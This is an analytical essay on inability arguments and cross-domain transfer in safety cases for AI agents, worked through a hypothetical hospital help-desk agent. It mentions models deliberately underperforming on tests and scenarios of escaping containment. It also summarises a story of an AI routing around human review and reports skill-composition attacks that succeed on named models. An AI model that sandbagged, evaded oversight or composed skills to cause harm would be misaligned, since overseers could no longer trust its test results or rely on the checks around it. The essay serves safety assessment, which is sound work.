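# Weak Cross-Domain Transfer as Evidence in Safety Cases for Deployed AI Agents

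## Safety cases, inability arguments and AI agents

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and railways, and since 2024 AI developers and governments have been adapting the practice to the most capable AI models. In a safety case, a developer can make an inability argument, which claims that the AI system could not cause serious harm even if it, or the person using it, tried. For an AI agent (a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account), one way the developer can support this argument is by showing weak cross-domain transfer, meaning that skill in the tasks the developer trained it on carries over poorly to dangerous tasks. The strength of this evidence depends on how models acquire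 abilities and how well tests detect them.

### What goes into a safety case

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. The scope, or operating context, specifies which system the case covers, who may use it and with what access, and which later changes would require a new case. The objective defines "safe enough"; the paper's example is a yearly probability below one in ten million that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The evidence is a set of observable facts, such as test results. The argument connects the evidence to the objective, usually by breaking one large claim into smaller ones.

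*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the sample claim that a model cannot perform some harmful task X. The model's failure on a set of tests supports this claim only with an argument that gives reason to think a model able to do X would have passed them. The developer bears the burden of proof. Buhl and colleagues have reviewers assume that the system is unsafe unless they are given a convincing argument that it is safe.

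*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal use of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. In energy, petrochemicals and transport, safety assurance had traditionally meant showing that a design followed prescribed rules. Accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s led critics to question that approach, because following the rules gave companies little reason to examine their systems as a whole. Safety cases later spread to aerospace, defence and self-driving cars. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, regulators commonly have to approve a safety case before granting a licence to build or operate.

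Buhl and colleagues report that most practitioners think safety cases work, but that there is little empirical evidence either way. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) discusses Haddon-Cave's review of the crash of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft. The review led Haddon-Cave to propose replacing safety cases with "risk cases", so that evaluators would concentrate on finding possible failures. The worry was that a safety argument can leave out something important without the evaluators noticing. Inability arguments are vulnerable to this, since the omission may well be a route to harm that nobody thought to test.

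### Why AI developers and governments took up the idea

Many AI companies already had safety frameworks, which are company-wide plans for measuring and reducing risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. A safety case applies to a single system, and in it the developer also has to justify the framework, for instance by explaining why a model below a certain capability threshold is safe to release.

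Buhl and colleagues think this suits an industry in which nobody can yet specify rules that would reliably keep risk low and developers know far more about their systems than regulators do. Britain's AI Safety Institute (AISI, since renamed the AI Security Institute) gave a similar reason in *Safety cases at AISI* (2024), which announced a research programme on safety cases. It said that developers take different approaches in a fast-moving field, and that each can fit a safety case to its own system. By then Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both included versions of the idea in their policies.

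OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) extends the use of safety cases from release to training. The company wants structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, though it treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard. These practices remain voluntary in Britain, which has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists the absence of safety evidence before release as one of ten gaps.

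Safety cases for AI agents lack some of what makes them work for aircraft. Aircraft engineers write a specification, build to it and test against it. Lee and colleagues point out that AI developers discover what a model can do after training it, and that further training or new surrounding software can change its abilities again. A company that builds on another firm's model may not control when that model changes.

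Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, object that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but dropped much of the method. They write that an aerospace system is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that testing is one step among many. AI safety cases rely heavily on tests of the finished model. The criticism seems fair for most inability arguments. An appeal to weak transfer is a partial exception, because it rests on how the developer built the system, specifically which tasks it trained the model on.

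### Four kinds of argument

Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments a developer could make for an AI system's safety into four kinds. In an inability argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. In a control argument, the developer claims that it could not do so given the restrictions around it, such as monitoring or isolation from the internet. In a trustworthiness argument, the developer accepts that the system is capable of great harm and offers evidence that it reliably behaves as intended. In a deference argument, the developer relies on a credible AI adviser's judgement that the system is safe.

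They illustrate the scheme with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant, because the robber is in jail, because this particular robber does not steal, or because the head of security vouches for the arrangements.

An inability argument requires no claim about a model's goals, whether it would behave differently when unobserved, or whether a user might talk it into causing harm. If the model would fail even when trying its hardest, the argument doesn't depend on its motives or on the locks and monitors that a control argument needs. However, a more advanced system might deliberately do worse in tests than it can, as Clymer and colleagues note. The evidence for inability would then depend on the model's goals.

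Clymer and colleagues rate tests of dangerous abilities as close to usable and potentially strong enough to support a safety case on their own. They rate the tests as weak on scalability, meaning how far an argument still applies as systems become more powerful. An AI system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities.

In March 2024, *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* said that current systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing a catastrophe. AISI thought that year that capability tests were enough to rule out certain severe risks, such as an irreversible loss of human control. Inability has since become harder to argue for general-purpose models. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models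 would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. In one competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

Developers would therefore find it difficult to make a blanket claim of inability for a leading model. A developer may still hope to argue inability for a particular agent because it is strong only at the work it was built for. Weak transfer to other domains would let the developer keep this argument, the simplest of the four, while using a capable model.

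### From language model to agent

Developers build an agent in stages, starting with pretraining. They take a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable connection strengths called weights, and train it on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, much of it from the internet. A language model is trained to predict the next piece of text, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each error. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not specialised for a particular task.

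Post-training adapts the base model to chosen uses. One method is supervised fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on a specific dataset to improve its performance in the area it covers. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. Outputs can be judged by human raters or, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, by checking whether the answer is correct. Developers usually alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification.

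A model's trained domain is the set of task types that its developer deliberately covers, usually after pretraining. A developer who says it never trained a model on hacking probably means that hacking was not among those tasks. Pretraining has no such boundary. Developers do filter the text, sometimes to remove dangerous knowledge, but an ordinary pretraining collection touches on most subjects that people write about online, including computer security and biology.

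A language model on its own returns text. It becomes an agent when a developer adds a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, repeated attempts or a division of labour. The model can then write a command, have the software run it, read the result and choose the next command, for as many rounds as the task needs. Such products are widely used, and *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) documents 30 of the most widely deployed.

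The same model can do more with one scaffold than with another. Clymer and colleagues classify chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, as a scaffolding breakthrough that substantially improved the capabilities of language models. An inability claim about an agent therefore has to cover both the scaffold the developer ships and those that people might plausibly build later.

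### Testing for dangerous abilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that would help cause serious harm. In the procedure Clymer and colleagues describe, the developer names an unacceptable outcome, works out how someone might use the system to bring it about, and designs tasks that track whether the system could carry out that plan.

Evaluators often can't test a harmful plan directly, because asking a model to build a biological weapon, for instance, would be too dangerous. They instead use a proxy task, a safe task chosen so that failing it is meant to imply that the model can't cause the real harm. For a terrorist who wants weapons instructions from a chatbot, an example is a set of questions about bioweapon development, with a pass mark above 50%. For an AI system that breaks into a laboratory's servers to steal another model's weights, the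 proxy is identifying weaknesses in a login system when given the relevant information. For a system that supports itself financially on the internet, it is using a browser to open an account on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs.

Failing a proxy task shows that a system cannot cause a harm only if any system capable of the harm would pass the task. The proxy task should therefore be a step the attacker could not avoid, or something easier than the attack. If there is another way to cause the harm that does not need the tested skill, a system could fail the task and still be capable of the harm. Passing the task proves much less than failing it, since many people could open a Mechanical Turk account but could not live off the internet undetected.

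Even with a good proxy, success is stronger evidence of ability than failure is of inability. A developer can establish that a system has an ability by showing it succeed once or a few times, but a failure may reflect a poor prompt or too few attempts. The standard inability argument therefore also requires the developer to try fine-tuning the system to pass. Clymer and colleagues also recommend testing easier versions of each task to look for a margin of safety. A system that fails the easy versions is further from being dangerous than one that narrowly fails the hard one, and later improvements in scaffolding are less likely to make it dangerous.

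### The hospital agent

In a hypothetical example, a hospital group buys an agent to handle software tickets, which staff file when a program crashes, an account locks or a ward's printer drops off the network. The developer started with a general-purpose language model that had ordinary, broad pretraining. It fine-tuned the model on several years of resolved tickets, then used reinforcement learning on a simulated help desk, rewarding the model whenever its repair worked. The scaffold gives the agent access to the ticket queue, the group's technical manuals, an email account and a terminal where it can read logs, run scripts and restart services. The one-year contract includes updates.

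In its safety case, the developer claims that the agent cannot attack computer networks or assist weapons work, because the developer trained it on neither. The scope is this agent, with these tools, at this hospital group, for the year. The objective is that the chance of the agent causing or assisting a serious attack stays below an agreed figure. As evidence, the developer offers its post-training records and the agent's failures on two proxy tasks: breaking into a practice server with a known flaw, and answering a set of questions on dangerous biology. The developer connects this evidence to the claim with the argument from weak transfer, that skill at handling tickets does not bring these other skills.

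The developer might add that the terminal reaches only the help-desk servers. This is a control argument, and it may be a good one, but it does not support the inability claim, which must stay true even if an intruder copies the model and connects it to different tools.

The agent's help-desk training is also closer to cyberattacks than to weapons biology. Help-desk work routinely involves reading logs, writing scripts, handling passwords and spotting badly configured services, and attackers do all of these too. Weapons biology has almost nothing in common with that work, so the training is unlikely to have taught the agent much about it. But the base model's pretraining data included a great deal of both biology and network security, so "trained on neither" is true only of the agent's post-training.

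## What it means for a model to lack a capability

When the hospital agent's developer writes that the agent cannot attack computer networks, "cannot" may stand for any of four claims about, say, breaking into a server:

1. The agent did not break in during the test.
2. It does not break in under the best elicitation the testers tried. Elicitation is the effort made, by prompting, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning, to get a model's best performance.
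3. It could not break in under any elicitation that a realistic attacker could afford.
4. It would still be unable to break in after modest further training.

Each claim is stronger than the one before it. Suppose the developer gives the agent 20 attempts at the practice server, with its ordinary help-desk tools and a one-line instruction, and it fails all 20. Claim 1 is then true. Claim 2 adds nothing to claim 1 here, because the developer tried only one instruction and one set of tools. Claim 3 remains open, because an attacker could try hundreds of others. Suppose also that the model would succeed in 12 of 20 attempts after fine-tuning on 300 worked examples of break-ins. Claim 4 is then false, but the developer could not have learned this from the 20 failures, because the model was tested only without fine-tuning.

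Claim 4 matters for this hospital because the one-year contract includes updates, which may involve further training. An intruder who copied the weights could also train the model.

The line between claims 3 and 4 is blurry because fine-tuning can either draw out an ability a model already has or teach it a new one. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced OpenAI's programming model Codex, counts a model as capable of a task if prompting, or fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, can make it perform the task. The technique has to harness abilities "latent in the model rather than adding new capabilities". This is hard to establish because the fine-tuned model succeeds in either case. A developer can avoid the question by naming a budget, such as 1,000 examples and $10,000 of computing, and claiming that the model would fail after any training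 within it.

Readers easily take claim 1 for something stronger. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited research papers that evaluate language models and estimated that 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the specific models tested. In their view, a capability claim that doesn't say how the capability was elicited is a claim about one testing configuration. *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (2026) defines a capability as what a system can do under a stated evaluation protocol. That definition is sensible for reporting experiments, but a developer who adopted it could assert only claims 1 and 2, and the hospital also needs to know about conditions nobody tested.

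### Performance, competence and trying

Psychologists met the same ambiguity when they compared adults with infants and other animals. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished what a system knows (competence) from what it does when prompted to use that knowledge (performance), and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies this distinction to machines. Babies drop their toys as though they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show in which an object floats unsupported, so they may drop toys only because they have poor motor control. Other failures persist after researchers account for such limitations. Chimpanzees might fail to speak only because they have the wrong vocal tract, so researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never its grammar.

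Firestone also describes a machine failure that looks like missing competence. Kim and colleagues trained nine image-recognition networks on visual puzzles. The networks easily learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but stayed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. Because the networks had been trained on the task they failed, this is evidence for something like claim 4, at least for those networks and that amount of training, and it is much stronger evidence than the hospital agent's 20 failures.

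Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define a language model's competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They give three reasons why a competent model might fail: the test demands some unrelated skill, the model gets too little computation, or another process inside the network interferes. "Ideal conditions" is too generous a standard for a safety case, where the relevant conditions are those an attacker has the resources to create, as in claim 3.

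Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, start from what they take to be the working view among machine-learning researchers, that a model can do X if it reliably does X under some set of background conditions, such as the prompt and the sampling method. They add a condition about trying, so that a model can do X if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X when it tries to do X. A model is trying to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, which implies no will or intention. To check whether a model is trying to add 23 and 34, an evaluator changes 23 to 24, which should change the answer, and then rewords the question, which should not. The evaluator discards the outputs that fail this check and counts successes among the rest.

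If the hospital agent refused to attempt the break-in on 14 of the 20 occasions, only the other six are evidence about its ability. The refusals are evidence of a propensity, meaning how the agent tends to behave. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) points out that a model may know how to instruct someone in developing a bioweapon but refrain from doing so.

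A model is unable to do a task only if no suitable set of conditions exists, with or without the condition about trying. Harding and Sharadin propose testing the model under several sets of conditions. If it fails in all of them, the tester has established claim 2. Claim 3 also requires a reason to think that the untried conditions would not have helped.

Any of these definitions also needs a success rate. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) treats capability as the probability that a model solves a problem within a fixed computing budget, and sets two thresholds, one below which success is practically impossible and one above which it is reliable. A hospital would not buy a printer-repair agent that succeeded 1% of the time, but that rate might be enough for an attacker. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts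 is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At 1%, that is about 10% for ten attempts and 95% for 300. A ten-attempt test would therefore probably record no success, while an attacker who could make hundreds of attempts with little effort and without being noticed would probably succeed. Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful ones a single success may be cause for concern.

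### Where the accounts disagree

Suppose the agent can break into servers only by repeating published attack scripts it memorised during pretraining. On the working view, it can attack networks, because it reliably does so in some conditions. Harding and Sharadin would say it lacks the general ability, since the scripts would fail on a flaw it had never seen, but has a narrower ability, limited to places where it meets only flaws it has memorised. A hospital that runs old software with well-known flaws may be such a place, so the safety case for deploying the agent there can't rely on the absence of the general ability.

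Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model whose safety training works so well that no prompt ever gets it to try to produce hate speech. Intuitively the model has lost the ability, but it may still be true that it would succeed if it tried, in which case it still has the ability on their account. Philosophers call this the Lehrer-Chisholm objection, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, offers an explanation of why it is so powerful. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which requires that some action practically available to the model would lead to success, so the perfectly refusing model would lack the ability. For a safety case, it is more prudent to treat the model as still having the ability, because a little fine-tuning can undo this kind of training.

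If a perfect content filter blocks every harmful output, the system made up of the model and the filter lacks the ability to produce harmful outputs, but the model itself still has it. In a safety case, such a filter would therefore support a control argument, not an inability argument.

The accounts differ most clearly over fine-tuning. The hospital model is already capable of break-ins under the definition in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* if 300 examples are enough to elicit the ability. Harding and Sharadin regard the fine-tuned model as a different model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the original. They suggest that the amount of computing needed for the fine-tuning could measure how hard the ability is to elicit. An intruder with the weights could do the same things under either account.

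### Level and gain

The developer's appeal to weak transfer brings in a different kind of measurement. Transfer studies measure gain, which is how much training in one domain changes performance in another. The risk depends on the level of performance that the model ends up with. A common summary is the transfer ratio: the gain in the target domain from training elsewhere, divided by the gain from training in the target domain itself. Here are three hypothetical models, scored on how often they break into a practice server:

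| Model | Before help-desk training | After help-desk training | Gain | Gain from training on break-ins | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 0 points | 50 points | 0 |
| B | 2% | 2% | 0 points | 50 points | 0 |
| C | 2% | 12% | 10 points | 50 points | 0.2 |

A breaks in more than three times as often as C, although the transfer ratio alone makes C look the most dangerous and A and B look equally safe. A acquired the ability in pretraining, and the help-desk training added nothing. A developer who reports a gain of zero has ruled out one source of the ability but still has to report the model's level of ability.

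A model can also improve without its test score changing. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) examines tests on which models score near the maximum, and finds that transcripts of the models' work still contain information about their capabilities. Scores at the bottom of a scale can hide differences too. If a test gives credit only for a complete break-in, an agent that used to complete one of the five necessary steps and now completes four will score zero both times.

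### Who draws the borders of a domain

Any measurement of transfer between domains depends on how the domains are defined. The hospital agent's developer defined them by subject, separating help-desk work from network attacks. Subjects are easy to name in a contract, but two subjects can require many of the same skills.

Dividing domains by skill addresses that problem but raises the question of how skills combine. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) describes AI systems by eight cognitive capabilities and compares ways of pooling them. In a compensatory model, strength in one capability makes up for weakness in another, while in a weakest-link model, the poorest capability limits the result. If network attacks follow the weakest-link pattern, the hospital agent could have nearly every skill an attacker needs and still fail, and a tool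 that supplied the missing skill would be enough to make it dangerous.

Researchers can also draw boundaries by how similar the data is. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) describes an experiment with 100 models fine-tuned on Amazon reviews to classify text as positive or negative. The models had similar accuracy on the original data, but tests of specific capabilities helped predict how well each would do on data from other sources. Data similarity can be measured, but it can mislead. Logs from a failed login and a break-in may look almost alike yet require quite different skills.

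Fixing software flaws and exploiting them is a hard case for all three methods because the two activities have opposite purposes but start with the same skills. Both require finding the flaw and working out what triggers it. Someone fixing the flaw then has to change the code and check that the trigger no longer works, while someone exploiting it has to turn it into a way of controlling the machine. Much of the relevant text, such as bug reports, is useful for both.

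Anthropic reported that it had not explicitly trained Claude Mythos Preview to exploit software flaws. It attributed the ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. The AI Security Institute separately tested the model and found that it could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when directed to and given access. If a developer had classed repairing flaws as inside the trained domain and exploiting them as outside it, these improvements would have strengthened the model in both domains.

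There is still some reason to separate finding vulnerabilities from turning them into working attacks, as *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) does. In Anthropic's earlier tests, Claude Opus 4.6 caused well over 200 crashes at the two lowest of five levels of severity, but only one at the third. Mythos Preview, a later model, took full control of ten targets. The distinction therefore described Opus 4.6 fairly well and Mythos Preview poorly. If a safety case relies on such a distinction, the distinction needs to be checked again whenever the model changes.

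Inframethodology's *Performance and Competence* reports a related warning from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. When a person performs one sophisticated task, we can reasonably assume that they can perform many others, but we can't assume this of a machine. This gives the hospital's developer some reason to expect uneven skills, but it also weakens the evidence from the developer's proxy tasks. If machine abilities don't cluster as human ones do, an agent could fail a task that people find easy and still succeed at an attack that people find hard.

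### Outside the trained domain

"Outside the trained domain" could mean that a subject was absent from post-training, rare in pretraining, or absent from both. For the hospital agent, the developer's records support only the first meaning.

Rarity in the training data does affect performance. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cites two studies in which language models failed more often on counting and arithmetic problems when the numbers were rare in that data. But a subject that seems specialised to a hospital manager can still be common in public text. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* reports that Codex wrote worse code after prompts containing subtle bugs. The paper discusses unfamiliarity with buggy code as a possible explanation, but calls it unlikely to be a large factor because the model's training data, from the code-hosting site GitHub, contained plenty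 of poor-quality code. Network security was likewise familiar to the hospital agent's base model.

Even if the pretraining data contained nothing on a subject, the argument would still have a gap, because a model might build the ability from parts it learned separately. The overlap between fixing and exploiting flaws suggests this. To claim that the subject is completely absent, a developer would have to search the pretraining data or remove the subject from it before training. The hospital agent's developer may be unable to do either if another company trained the base model and keeps the data private.

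## The argument from weak transfer, premise by premise

To get from "we trained it on help-desk tickets" to "it cannot attack a network", the hospital agent's developer needs five premises:

1. The developer trained the agent in some domains and not in the dangerous one.
2. Skill gained in the trained domains carries over weakly to the dangerous one.
3. The agent's poor test results in the dangerous domain show that it lacks the ability, and not that the testers elicited it poorly.
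4. Every serious route to the harm needs ability in the dangerous domain.
5. All this holds throughout the deployment window, which is the period the safety case covers, including every change to the agent during it.

Therefore the agent cannot cause the harm.

Premises 3, 4 and 5 are enough for the conclusion. If the agent lacks the ability that every route needs, and nothing relevant changes during the year, then it doesn't matter how the developer trained the agent. Premises 1 and 2 are not enough, because the agent may have learned to break into servers during pretraining.

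The training history still matters, because nobody can test everything. A developer with good reason to expect that an agent lacks a skill can put more trust in tests the agent fails and can extend the result to untested tasks. Weak transfer gives no support to premise 4, but it gives some to premise 5, because an update that only adds help-desk training should add little hacking skill.

Suppose the developer is 95% sure of each of premises 3, 4 and 5, and the doubts are independent. It should then be about 86% sure (0.95³) that all three are true. If the doubts are related, the figure could be anywhere from 85% to 95%. A 14% chance that the argument fails leaves substantial doubt for the rest of the safety case to address, although it is not the same as a 14% chance of disaster.

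### The case that narrow training stays narrow

The AI safety researcher Olli Järviniemi has argued that developers could, without serious risk of catastrophe, train models to the level of top human experts in a few technical domains: proving formal theorems, writing software, and analysing and proposing machine-learning experiments. Developers would have to take precautions, such as running the model in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment) and having a second model watch for unusual outputs. They would also have to keep the model away from most of the internet and teach it language using text generated by existing language models and chosen to reveal little about the world.

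He gives three reasons to think such a model would not learn to escape containment. First, it would have very little information about the world, and working out anything useful from so little would take enormous computation. Second, training would put little pressure on it to think about anything beyond its inputs. A theorem prover gains nothing in training from knowing where its servers are, whereas human ancestors had to understand their surroundings to survive. Third, a catastrophic escape takes many separate skills. The model would have to understand its own situation, predict what people will do, carry out plans that extend beyond a single session, perhaps coordinate with copies of itself, and learn specific facts about the sandbox and the data centre.

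As a check, Järviniemi also proposes that developers regularly fine-tune the model during training on tasks it was never meant to learn and see how well it does. His examples are finding security flaws in programs and playing board games with hidden information, which involve guessing what an opponent knows. This test is demanding because a model that still failed would lack the ability even after some further training.

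Järviniemi's evidence came from models at the level of GPT-4. They were trained on internet text, which rewards a model for understanding people and the world. Even so, they struggled with tests of reasoning about other minds, showed little situational awareness and were far from able to escape containment. If that training left these skills weak, narrower training should leave them even weaker. But Claude Mythos Preview would fail Järviniemi's security check, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained it to exploit software flaws. This removes much of the support that GPT-4 gave his purest case, but doesn't refute it, because that case excludes training on internet text.

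The hospital agent is far from the purest case, because its base model learned from broad internet text, which gave it plenty of information about the world and pressure to model it. Järviniemi thinks his reasons also apply to ordinary language models, but to a lesser extent. The point about many separate skills applies best, but he was thinking of a model acting alone. An intruder who steers the hospital agent can supply the plan, the knowledge of the staff and a map of the network, leaving the agent with only the technical steps.

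In *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, Ruthenis argues that deep learning as now practised generalises weakly, even without specially chosen training data. On this view, neural networks need far more data than people do to develop a given ability, and what they learn stays as close to a lookup table as the data allows. That would support premise 2, but it would not help the hospital much, because a lookup table compiled from the internet would include many published attack scripts.

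### The case for shared machinery

Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two AI researchers, argued over the same issue in an online conversation in September 2021. Ngo suggested that an AI trained to prove theorems could become far better at it than any human without acquiring goals in the outside world. Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems takes will predictably think abilities are more separate than they are. Humans, he said, prove theorems by reusing the reasoning they developed for chipping handaxes and dealing with each other. Someone who understood how that reasoning works would find it more plausible that skill at theorems could extend to making tools and manipulating people.

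Yudkowsky compared this to building a system that drives red cars well. It could not lack the basic ability to drive blue cars merely because nobody had trained it on them. A designer might get it to refuse to drive blue cars, but refusal is a behaviour and would not support an inability argument. He also pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. In an earlier debate, the economist Robin Hanson had expected AI to need separate training in many domains, and GPT-3 generalised more than even Yudkowsky had argued it should.

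Ngo answered that there is also a bias in the other direction, because we tend to lump human abilities together when we don't know how they work. Yudkowsky agreed, and gave the example of someone who had never heard of eyes and ears, or of the separate brain areas behind them, and who would assume that anything able to see could also hear. So a developer who doesn't know how abilities work can either overestimate or underestimate transfer, and we can't tell from either bias which estimate is right.

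The two disagreed less about theorem provers than the red and blue cars suggest. Yudkowsky said that his model of intelligence did not rule out a superhuman theorem prover that memorised many shallow patterns and searched through their combinations. He expected such a prover to generalise towards dangerous abilities more slowly than systems trained on profitable work. Science worried him more than mathematics, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and plan experiments. His warning was about systems well beyond human level, so it doesn't apply directly to an agent that repairs printers. But help-desk work requires diagnosing real systems and acting on them, so it is closer to science than to pure mathematics.

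Järviniemi replies to the handaxe example that the dependence may run only one way. Creatures that can reason about handaxes and each other can prove theorems, but something that can prove theorems may not be able to reason about handaxes and people. Mathematics underlies many other skills, while toolmaking and manipulation underlie very few. For example, toolmaking uses some geometry and manipulation uses some game theory. A theorem prover would therefore need to gain much more ability before it could manipulate anyone. This reply works well for theorem provers but less well for the hospital agent, because reading logs and writing scripts are parts of both help-desk work and network attacks.

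They also disagreed about abilities that don't help a model in training. Ngo argued that a model that answers questions without acting in the physical world would lack many of the traits needed to achieve goals there, since those traits would do little to improve its performance in training. Yudkowsky mentioned Transformer-XL, a language model that, as he recalled it, handled passages about ten times longer than those it was trained on. Järviniemi found this unconvincing, and I think most engineers would agree with him. The mechanism was designed to handle longer text, which is a much weaker form of generalisation than learning to escape from a data centre.

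In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares makes the stronger prediction that some AI system will eventually generalise far enough beyond its training to master physics, bioengineering and psychology, probably without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humans, similarly, reached the moon although evolution never selected anyone for rocket engineering. He thinks this will happen because many kinds of training teach the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, so a system that learns them in one place can use them elsewhere.

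If Soares is right, weak transfer in today's model is little evidence about a later model that has crossed the threshold. He admits that people who doubt his position now will probably keep doubting it until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expects has already appeared. A developer can't refute a prediction like that by measuring transfer, but it can limit its safety case to the model it measured.

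A commenter on Soares's post asked how hard it is to turn one ability into another. Someone before the industrial revolution might have reasoned that matter and energy are fundamentally the same, that people would soon command vast amounts of energy, and that they would therefore soon create vast amounts of matter. The premises are true, but making even a human-sized pile of matter would take far more energy than people can generate. Although the commenter was asking about scientific skill and the coherent pursuit of goals, the same point applies to any two abilities with a common basis. The common basis makes transfer possible, but we have to measure how much transfer a given amount of training produces.

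### Routes to harm outside the dangerous domain

Premise 4 would fail even if transfer were zero. Suppose an impostor files a ticket in the name of a doctor who has lost access to her account. The hospital agent looks up the procedure in the manual, resets the password and emails the new one to the address on the ticket. The impostor can now read patient records. Each step is ordinary help-desk work, unaffected by the agent's failures on the practice server.

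*Runaway Reaction* (2026) formalizes this problem for "skills", add-on packages that extend what an agent can do. Let C(*s*) be the set of capabilities in skill *s*, and let G(*s*) be every ordered sequence that uses one or more of them, each at most once. Combining skills *s* and *t* pools their capabilities, so the combined set of sequences, G(*s* ⊕ *t*), contains both G(*s*) and G(*t*). If every sequence in the combined set is safe, each skill is safe alone. But skills that are safe alone may be unsafe together, because the combined set also includes sequences that mix capabilities from both.

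The number of mixed sequences grows quickly. A skill with three capabilities allows 3 + 6 + 6 = 15 sequences, so two such skills that share no capabilities allow 30 when used separately. Together they allow 1,956, of which 1,926 mix the two skills. Most of these will be useless or harmless, but a developer who tested each skill alone has examined none of them.

*Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) measured the effect in 150 test cases. With one skill at a time, attacks succeeded in less than 2% of cases on every model. With two skills and neutral instructions, the rate rose to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4 and 48.1% for GPT-5.5, but stayed at 1.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers studied dangerous pairings, so these figures do not show how often ordinary pairings are dangerous. Opus 4.6 probably scored low because it was more cautious. Caution is a propensity, so a developer could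 not cite that score as evidence of inability.

Something similar could happen inside a single model. In *Deep Deceptiveness*, Soares imagines an AI whose developers have trained it to avoid deceptive thoughts. It notices that sending long instructions to a laboratory causes delays, which are due to human review. Unable to think about the reviewers directly, it translates the problem into an abstract puzzle, solves that, and produces a schedule that avoids the review. Translating a hard problem into an easier form is useful almost everywhere, so training it away would make the model far less capable. Soares calls the details of the story unlikely. The story is about deception, but it also shows why developers cannot make combinations of skills impossible by removing one dangerous skill.

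Premise 4 is more plausible for the worst harms, because there are limits to what an agent can do by combining skills. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) predicts that the riskiest scenarios will involve several dangerous capabilities at once, which fits Järviniemi's point that catastrophe takes many separate skills. An agent cannot design a biological weapon by combining password resets and printer repairs, though a password reset may be all an intruder needs to enter a hospital network.

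#### Other agents and people

The missing ability may also come from other agents. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of agents producing a financial report. One finds news and company filings, another extracts the figures, a third runs code to analyse trends, and a coordinating agent assigns the work and writes the summary. The group can do financial analysis although no member can do it alone. People can also fill gaps, for instance by doing narrow tasks that need expertise or physical work.

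*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that such groups could overcome limits that keep individual systems safe, such as narrow domains, though it calls discussion of these effects in advanced agents quite speculative. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a theoretical model to suggest that operators could raise a group's ability just by improving how its members communicate and divide tasks. Tests of individual agents would miss this gain because the agents themselves would be the same as before.

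An intruder with a separate hacking agent might want the hospital's agent only for its terminal and its access to staff accounts. The attack could then succeed through the hospital's agent even if the inability claim is true of it. More generally, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) distinguishes a capability, which is a source of risk, from the resulting harm, which depends on where and how people deploy the system.

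#### Harm from what the agent cannot do

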